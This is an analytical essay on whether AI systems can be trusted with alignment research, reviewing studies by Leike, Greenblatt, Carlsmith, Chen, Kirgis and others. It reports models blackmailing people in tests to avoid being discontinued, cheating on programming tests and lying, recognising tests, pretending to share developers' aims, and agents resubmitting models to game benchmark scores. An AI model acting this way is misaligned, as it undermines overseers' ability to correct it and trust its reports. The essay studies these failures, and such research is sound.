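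Most real tasks are possible, so false claims will be less common in ordinary work. But the share of success claims that are true depends on how many tasks are beyond the system. Suppose it completes every task within its ability and says so, and falsely claims success on 29% of the others. If half of the tasks are beyond it, about 78% of its claims of success are true. If nine in ten are beyond it, only about 28% are. The system is equally honest in both cases, but its claims are much less reliable when the problems are hard. People can find false claims about programs by running better tests, but on open alignment questions they may have little to go on except what the system tells them.

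An AI that falsely claims its program works can usually establish that it failed, but an AI that is unjustifiably confident about an open question may have no way to find out. Training that stops false claims about programs may therefore do little to improve an AI's judgment of whether a collection of safety evidence is sufficient.

### The case that training can fix this

Leike, who has worked on these problems for years, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning made him nervous in early 2025. Some often cheated on programming tests or lied, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. By the end of the year, Anthropic's automated audits found much less misbehaviour, and models from OpenAI and Google had improved too.

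Leike was most impressed by how simple the remedies were. His colleagues produced some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model to stop harmful behaviour by models working independently. The rate of this behaviour in their tests fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

A model might behave well in an audit only because it recognises the test. Leike reports that his colleagues found training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After they removed that data, the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. This is evidence that recognising tests did not produce most of the improvement in audits, at least in that model.

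Others share some of his optimism. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though it adds that the improvement hasn't kept pace with the higher stakes. Competence and good aims have recently improved together in commercial models, which counts against a strong version of the claim that only competence generalizes.

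Leike's and Greenblatt's accounts of some of the same models conflict less than they seem to. A model can do better on audits of harmful behaviour and still oversell difficult research. A fixed set of test tasks also becomes easier as models improve. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of the tasks near the limit of its ability and never on others. If 30% of the test tasks are near its limit, it cheats on 12% of the whole test. For a more capable successor with the same tendency, only 5% of the tasks might be that hard, and its rate would fall to 2%. Greenblatt suspects that something like this affects the companies' results. Researchers could find out by making the tasks harder for each new model.

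Leike agrees that the success so far came "on easy mode", while people can still read and understand what the models produce. He doesn't know why his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which the team has known answers, so methods that encourage more reasoning have little effect. If so, the failure is weaker evidence about tasks where reasoning does help, which may include alignment research.

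He also suggests ways around poor research judgment. Developers could train models on examples of good research choices. They could also let models try many ideas, then pick out the most interesting results and have the models repeat those experiments several times. The second approach would work well for experiments, because repetition exposes lucky results. But repetition wouldn't expose a mistaken assumption that affects every run in the same way, and someone still has to decide which results are interesting.

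In the comments on *Alignment is not solved*, a critic objected that people can't isolate and check all the small judgments in research. Leike replied that most of these judgments don't matter much. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and adjust their instructions. He added that developers can collect examples from alignment researchers, and that models don't need to go far beyond them to automate research at a human level. He conceded that improving performance on fuzzy tasks remains one of the plan's biggest weak points.

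These replies are reasonable for a system about as good as its supervisors, but examples from researchers would also teach it the researchers' mistakes.

### Redirecting skill with a final stage of training

Supporters of handing alignment research to AI also reply that they expect a system to get most of its skill from tasks that are easy to check, then learn in a shorter final stage to use that skill on tasks that are hard to check. Yin and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since a little training on chat brought out ability that their model already had.

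If people judge the answers in the final stage, they could again pass on their own mistakes. The supporters answer that training can reward how a system improves its views rather than the views themselves. Researchers could give the system new evidence and check whether it changes its views as much as the most reasonable people would. For example, a system that has judged a model honest should become less confident in that judgment when told that the honesty test had leaked into the model's training data. If the system responds sensibly in many such cases, the supporters would expect its conclusions to be at least as good as the ones those people would reach with far more time.

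This is a better target than agreement, because people can often tell whether a change of mind is sensible without knowing the final answer. But reasonable people can share an assumption that makes them ignore the evidence against it, and a system that imitated them faithfully would ignore it too. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the possibility of training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which has a similar limit. The system might learn a lot about what drives a model's behaviour, but if the tests don't reliably measure honesty, predicting their results may not teach it to recognise honesty.

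Bowkis and colleagues also argue that models' success at writing doesn't show that skill from checkable tasks will carry over to all fuzzy ones, because writing is easy to supervise and developers can train models on it directly.

If each system then helps to train its successor, errors might build up along the chain, but they needn't. Let eₙ be the error in the judgment or aims of generation n. Suppose each handover passes on a share c of the existing error and adds a new error d, so that

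eₙ₊₁ = c·eₙ + d.

If the chain starts with no error and each generation corrects half of the error it inherits, c is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2d. If each generation corrects nothing, c is 1 and the error reaches 10d after ten handovers. If each generation makes the inherited error 20% worse, c is 1.2 and the error reaches about 26d after ten handovers.

The supporters hope that small steps will keep c below 1, because each system can recognise and repair its successor's errors. This seems likely for programming errors. But the earlier argument suggests that c could be 1 or more for errors in a system's aims, since each system would judge its successor by the aims it already has. Shared mistakes about open alignment questions might not shrink either. A chain of systems could therefore become better at programming while keeping a serious error in its aims or its view of alignment.

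Both sides agree that the plan fails if the first system only pretends to share its developers' aims. Supporters think researchers can learn by experiment to detect or avoid such pretence. Critics reply that training against the signs of pretence may remove the signs but not the pretence, so researchers might not know whether they had succeeded.

### Accuracy and aims have to be judged together

Even so, people regularly delegate decisions to others whose aims differ from their own. A client may hire a financial adviser who charges more than she would like, because the adviser knows more about investing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this makes sense. Its model includes an agent's accuracy, its aims and its "reach", meaning the options available to it.

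In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. With no further information, she should always open it, for an average of 2. Bob can look into another box and learn one value that isn't in Alice's. If he shares her aims, he will leave her box shut when he learns that it doesn't contain the 8, because the remaining values average −1, and open it otherwise. Alice then gets an average of 2.33, so she should let him decide.

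But suppose Bob's payoff from opening the box is, with equal probability, either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's. In the first case, he opens it whatever he learns, so his information is worth nothing to her and she averages 2. In the second, he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, and she averages 1.83. Overall she averages about 1.92, slightly less than if she had decided for herself. Bob knows as much as before, but he no longer uses what he knows for her benefit.

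Greater accuracy can make up for differences in aims, up to a point. If Bob could see exactly what was in Alice's box, he would never open it when it held −5, even with the same differences as before. Alice would average at least 3.17 and should let him decide. But if he always gained an extra 6 from opening, he would open the box even when he saw a −5. Alice would average 2 again, so Bob's perfect knowledge would not help her.

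Reach, the range of options an agent can use, also matters. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, but Alice can use only three boxes, while Bob can use those and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice's average is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, since an AI system with more options than people have may be able to do more harm.

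Herrmann and colleagues also ask when Alice should let Bob make every possible decision for her. If they share the same aims and options, she should do so only if she has what they call total trust in his beliefs. For every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t, this requires

E_Alice[X | E_Bob[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

In other words, if she learned only that Bob expected X to be at least t, she would also expect X to be at least t. If their aims may differ, the condition is stricter. After learning exactly what he believes and wants, she would have to share his preferences between any two actions.

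Delegating only some decisions requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks rain and no rain equally likely, and knows that Bob will say 60% if it is certain to rain and 40% if it is certain not to. His probabilities are badly wrong, but she should still let him decide whether to accept any bet on rain at a fixed price, even if she has no reason to trust him about anything else. He will never do worse than she would, and he will do better at prices between 40% and 60%.

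The model treats both parties as perfectly consistent decision-makers, which neither people nor AI systems are. It also requires Alice to estimate Bob's accuracy and aims, and those estimates are missing for open alignment questions. Still, it shows why Bob's record in mathematics can't settle whether Alice should defer to him. If opening the box stands for deploying a new AI system, the record is some evidence of how well Bob can tell what is inside, but almost no evidence of what he gains from opening it. To learn about his aims, Alice would have to watch him decide about boxes whose contents she later discovers, and have grounds to think that he decides the same way when she will never discover the contents.

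## AI systems on alignment problems, and tests that could extend the evidence

Much alignment research consists of experiments, so people can watch AI systems make research decisions and later see the results of many of them. These decisions are better evidence of judgment on open alignment questions than proofs are, because they concern the same subject. But questions on the same subject can require different skills, so the third condition, that the open questions draw on the ability that produced the record, may still not hold.

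### How people evaluate research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement has improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and further experiments or mathematics help settle disagreements. In conceptual research, experiments and mathematics aren't available when people need the answer, so they can only think and argue. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates.

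Carlsmith treats much of experimental alignment research as normal science, for example a 2025 study in which models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in other ways. Conceptual research, in his account, includes identifying new dangers, criticising alignment methods that nobody can test yet, and combining evidence into an argument that a system is safe. The overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe is therefore partly conceptual, even if every study behind it is an experiment.

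Carlsmith's categories sort research by how people can check it, not by the abilities needed to produce it. Relativity took extraordinarily original thinking, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because mathematics and observation could test it. A theory of when AI systems begin to scheme might take similar thinking, and people might have to rely on it before they can test it. That would make it harder to find out whether an AI system's ability in checkable work carries over to such a theory, but it wouldn't show that the theory requires a different ability.

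People have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research than of evaluating normal science. Physicists and biologists have often reached agreement and made clear progress, while philosophers have kept disagreeing. But Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about AI systems' ability to do human-style philosophy. In 2025 he already found the best systems better at it than most smart undergraduates. He also points out that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion. People could therefore recognise good philosophy of this kind in an AI system's work without knowing the right answers.

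This claim is narrower than saying that the system's conclusions would be true. Excellent philosophers defend opposite views, so a system could match them and still be wrong about whether a model is safe. Carlsmith accepts this. He wants AI systems that do conceptual research as well as the best human experts, and hopes that an enormous amount of such work would eventually lead to accurate conclusions.

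### From experiments to conceptual research

Carlsmith expects AI systems to automate experimental alignment research before conceptual research, because experiments provide feedback and companies have commercial reasons to automate similar work in other sciences. He argues that success with experiments would help a great deal with conceptual research, because people could use vast amounts of automated experimental research to improve how they evaluate conceptual work.

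Some of these experiments would test ways of examining the work itself. In a debate, one AI system argues for the true answer to a question and another argues for a false one, and researchers record how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the true one. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether an AI assistant helps readers find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce those results.

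Other experiments would examine the system that produced the work. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it would do on level 3 after training on levels 1 and 2. Automated researchers could run thousands of such experiments with different subjects and training methods.

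Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a human-level alignment researcher without a major conceptual advance, though he admits that they may need one. He answers the objection that they must first do the conceptual research themselves by arguing that developers don't need to make discoveries in physics to build an AI physicist. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence for the system's safety was sufficient.

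The argument gives a good reason to expect progress, but it is weakest for the mistakes that most need catching. Researchers can only plant mistakes they recognise, so a method that helps readers find these may be useless against an assumption that everyone shares. Researchers would also have to judge whether a method that works for string theory will work for alignment strategy, which no experiment in string theory can test. Carlsmith himself leaves open how much such methods can do, and he doubts, for example, that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it in front of them.

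### Conceptual judgment in ordinary science

A critic replied to Carlsmith that ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgment. The critic had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the measurements would probably have confirmed both. According to the critic, the shorter figure was the time the chemical took to leave the gap between two cells. Researchers had wrongly assumed that the chemical left mainly by reabsorption, when most of it drifted away. More data wouldn't have corrected this mistake unless somebody had first asked what the experiment was measuring.

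If the critic is right, a good record in science is stronger evidence about open alignment questions than Carlsmith's categories suggest. A system that often notices such mistakes in biology has shown some of the judgment needed to notice when an honesty test really measures whether a model recognises tests. Companies that want AI biologists will have to develop this judgment in their systems, whether or not they care about alignment.

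But the objection also weakens the plan to start with experiments. A system could repeat and report both measurements accurately and pass every check on its work without asking whether they measured the same thing. If automated researchers did this in alignment, they could run thousands of sound experiments and misinterpret the results. The experimental stage would then depend on the conceptual judgment it was supposed to help produce.

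Carlsmith replied, correctly, that once somebody suggests the shorter figure measures something else, experiments can test the suggestion. But the critic pointed out that although people can usually confirm a flaw that a system names in a paper, they can't confirm that it missed nothing when it says the paper looks fine. Suppose a system names flaws in 30 of 100 papers, and all 30 turn out to be real. Its record looks perfect, but if 20 of the other papers also have serious flaws, it missed 40% of the flawed papers.

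A scientific record is therefore most useful as evidence if it goes beyond a count of successful experiments and includes the hidden assumptions that the system noticed without a hint, along with an estimate of how many it missed.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

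The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks for each problem. On each benchmark, a method's result was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

Chen and colleagues combined these results with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method achieves 50% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 35%, but the geometric mean is about 23%. An agent therefore gained little by improving on some benchmarks and neglecting others.

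The agents made progress on all ten problems. On a further benchmark that the agents had never seen, their top method for each problem also did better than no training. The selected methods nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with an AI auditor, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Progress on several measures of a problem was therefore some evidence of progress on the problem itself.

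Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. The proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good but their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best would score about 8 points above the average.

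Agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. But in this experiment the agents could soon tell from the score which directions were worth pursuing, while on an open question they would have to judge that themselves.

A smaller experiment found differences between methods that benchmark scores missed. Chen and colleagues had agents accept only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the scored benchmarks, but in the auditor's conversations the new method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, and the new method for flattery did worse.

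In the experiment closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained Opus model scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had chosen the data to improve the audit score, so the audit was not an independent test.

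The study is strong evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment research when people have already decided what to measure. This evidence extends slightly beyond the measurements the agents tried to improve, because Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on measurements the agents hadn't seen. The study provides little evidence about whether an agent could find a danger that nobody had listed, or judge whether a model that passes all ten tests is safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

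### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, but no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving a new kind of data. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing power, to write a paper. The researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results.

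They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing systems. Their literature reviews impressed the original researchers, who also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents went wrong when they had to decide what their results meant and what to do next. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent that studied personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting new data from signals inside the model. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

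A safety assessment could contain the same mistake. An agent that looks for scheming in six ways and finds none has some evidence that there is none, but it hasn't shown that a seventh way would also find none. In the study, an expert who had spent months on the question noticed the mistake, but on an open alignment question the expert might make it too.

The agents had access to the right criticism, because each could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which objected that failure with six measures didn't show that none would work. It never recommended acceptance across many rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach, though both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. This suggests that the model could recognise the flaw but didn't use that ability to improve the research, so the fourth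 condition may have failed rather than the third. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that the AI reviewer might reject every paper, since both papers were bad and they couldn't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

The agents were more honest than some other evidence would suggest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their results didn't support.

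The study covers only two questions, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the agent software was at fault, they repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Most of the same failures occurred, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

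Chen's agents and the rejected papers' main agents used the same model, so a difference in basic ability can't explain why one group did well and the other badly. The tasks differed in more than whether they had a score, because a paper for a leading conference also has to be original and well written. Still, one would expect this contrast if the model was much better at pursuing a measurable goal than at judging what its results meant. The two rejected papers addressed questions that further experiments could help answer, so they are evidence about judgment in normal science. Judging whether a new system is safe enough to deploy may be harder.

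### Questions that divide decision theorists

Researchers have also tested AI systems on purely conceptual problems. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The set includes capability questions, which have answers that experts accept, and attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of both kinds. In one attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither player's choice affects the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because an agent that cooperates has strong evidence that its copy will too.

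Oesterheld and colleagues compared models from several companies and found that those with better scores on the capability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. The better reasoners' preference could be evidence for the theory, but these models may also have learned from similar texts, or from people with similar views. The capability scores show that skill can extend to an abstract subject where experts agree on the answers, but not which side is right where experts disagree.

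*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two models are by counting how often they choose the same answer to its questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. A much higher figure would show that the models are similar, which could make each a good predictor of the other, but it wouldn't show that either reasons well.

### Practising on questions with known answers

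Developers who can't supervise a task directly may train a system on tasks they can supervise and rely on it to generalise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would then have to predict how it generalises, because they can't measure its performance on the task they care about. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) proposes basing such predictions on similar cases with known answers, as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before flight.

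Clymer and colleagues ran 69 tests in which they trained a reward model to judge answers to one kind of instruction and then tested it on another. The model had to pick which of two answers followed the instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. When trained instead on easy visual puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones.

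These results are misleading as evidence of transfer, because the models tended to prefer answers that resembled ordinary internet text, and in many tests the better answer was also the more ordinary one. Clymer and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for which this preference would give the wrong result. One was to name a barking animal without using capital letters, but it included a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed on these instructions, apparently because they had learned to recognise what a typical person would write rather than what the instruction required.

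Clymer's team also measured how much of a model's success came from the training. Let S be its accuracy on the new task after training on the old one, and Z the accuracy of always choosing the answer that the model finds more predictable as text. Let T be the best accuracy that the model reaches when researchers train it on the new task too. Then

elicitation = S/T and differential elicitation = (S − Z)/T.

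Suppose S is 84%, Z is 80% and T is 90%. Elicitation is about 93%, so the model seems to use nearly all of its ability on the new task. But differential elicitation is only about 4%, because a preference for predictable text would have scored almost as high.

On the 15 hardest cases, methods that used the model's internal signals did better than ordinary training but were still close to chance or worse on six. The models are several years old, and newer ones might do better, but the difficulty that Clymer and colleagues exposed doesn't depend on a model's age. A system can transfer well across many subjects by following a rule that happens to fit all of them, then fail on cases where that rule gives the wrong answer.

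Such tests are better at ruling out a training method than at proving that one works. If a method fails when researchers know the answers, they have little reason to trust it when they don't. If it succeeds, they still have to judge whether the step from programming to history resembles the step from checkable experiments to open alignment questions. Developers who keep adjusting a method until it passes the 15 cases may also end up with one that works only on those cases.

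### Rediscovery, unpublished research and forecasts

In his Redwood Research essay on deference, Ryan Greenblatt suggests tests closer to the work people want to hand over. He assumes that researchers have separately ruled out scheming, and that a system doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test. If either assumption is false, good results on these tests could be worthless.

Researchers could train a system without the later results of a field that is now well understood, then test whether it can make progress from a time when the field's basic ideas were unsettled. For example, they could train a system only on text from before 1887 and ask it how strong the evidence for the luminiferous aether was. If the system often doubted mistaken theories and supported sound ones, it would have shown judgment beyond repeating what experts believed. Greenblatt thinks tests of this kind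 would be the most thorough, because people can check the answers.

Greenblatt also expects these tests to be hard to set up. Far less text survives from before 1887 than today's systems learn from. He suggests that an existing model could help teach the new one, but the existing model might pass on hints about later discoveries. If researchers picked only theories that turned out to be false, a system that doubted everything would get full marks, so they would also need to include theories that turned out to be true. Even then, success in physics would be less relevant to strategic decisions about AI, which Greenblatt thinks are harder to test with historical examples.

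Another test would use unpublished conceptual research. Greenblatt says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have such work on questions close to those he wants AI systems to answer. A system couldn't have memorised this research, so researchers could see whether it reaches the same findings or improves on them.

But scoring a system by its agreement with the researchers would again reward it for sharing their mistakes, so the test would show whether the system can do conceptual research like that of particular human experts, not whether its conclusions are true. Greenblatt might accept that limit, because he considers matching top human experts a reasonable target. He names four thoughtful researchers who disagree widely about AI risk and thinks that judgment as good as any of theirs would probably be enough.

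Forecasts can be checked without expert agreement, because events eventually show whether they were right. Greenblatt imagines a system that has never been directly trained to forecast and is given ample resources to make the best forecasts it can. It would have to decide how to approach the problem, which evidence to trust and how to combine conflicting estimates. It might even train a copy of itself to forecast. Success would be evidence that it could apply its general abilities to an unfamiliar problem of judgment, and that it would make the effort without having been rewarded for forecasting.

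The test loses much of this value once developers train systems on forecasting, because a good score may then reflect a skill specific to forecasting. Developers could address this by training on some tasks of this kind and testing on others. Like forecasting tournaments for people, the test also works only for questions that events settle soon enough to be useful.

### Extrapolating from what people can check

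Greenblatt would also like to measure how performance changes as answers become harder to check. Ideally, researchers would draw curves that also show the effects of task length and the quality of oversight during training, then extend them to tasks that nobody can check. He doesn't expect real results to be this tidy.

Researchers could study the effect of oversight by training one copy of a system with careful reviewers and another with reviewers who have only a few minutes for each answer. Careful reviewers would then grade both copies. If the copy trained with hurried reviewers did much worse, it probably learned to produce answers that pass a quick review. The other copy might then have learned to produce answers that pass a careful review, and could fail on tasks too hard for careful reviewers to check. If the two copies did equally well, developers would have some reason to think that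 good performance didn't depend on the quality of oversight.

An invented example shows how such a curve can mislead. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and researchers measure difficulty by the time an expert needs to check an answer. The system is right on 92% of questions that take one hour to check, 89% of those that take 10 hours and 86% of those that take 100 hours. Its accuracy falls 3 points with each tenfold increase in checking time, so a straight line predicts 80% for questions that take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

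Now suppose that some of the harder questions depend on a false assumption the system learned from its trainers, and that it gets only 10% of those right. Its accuracy on the others follows the straight line exactly.

| Time to check | Straight line | Questions that depend on the false assumption | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| 10 hours | 89% | 0% | 89% |
| 100 hours | 86% | 0% | 86% |
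| 1,000 hours | 83% | 20% | 68% |
| 10,000 hours | 80% | 70% | 31% |

The first three results fit the line perfectly, so testing the system on more questions of the same difficulty wouldn't reveal the problem. Paying for 1,000 hours of checking per question wouldn't reveal it either if the reviewers share the false assumption. On the questions it affects, they would mark the system's wrong answers as right and its few right answers as wrong. They would record an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 84%, which is slightly above the predicted figure, while the true accuracy is 68%.

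Comparing copies with different reviewers wouldn't help either if hurried and careful reviewers share a false assumption, because both copies will learn it and the quality of oversight will seem hardly to matter. The curve is more useful for detecting mistakes that better reviewers would catch, because copies with worse reviewers should then do visibly worse. Greenblatt recognises that more effort doesn't always produce a highly accurate answer in philosophy and other conceptual work. He still thinks that studying generalisation should give some indication of whether a system is reproducing its reviewers' errors.

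Long projects are a smaller obstacle for the AI system than for the people who check its work. If a system works 50 times as fast as a person, a three-week test can cover about three years of one person's work. But Greenblatt warns that people may need many months or several years to check that work, because judging a long conceptual argument can take nearly as much work as producing it. A laboratory that has to decide within months whether to deploy the system's successor would get the test result too late.

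Some decisions, such as building a more capable AI system, are also too dangerous to include in a test. Greenblatt expects behavioural tests to give developers a decent indication of whether their methods are improving, but not a high level of assurance. He thinks the testing would probably be a mess if developers had only a few months for it, and much easier if they had a few years.
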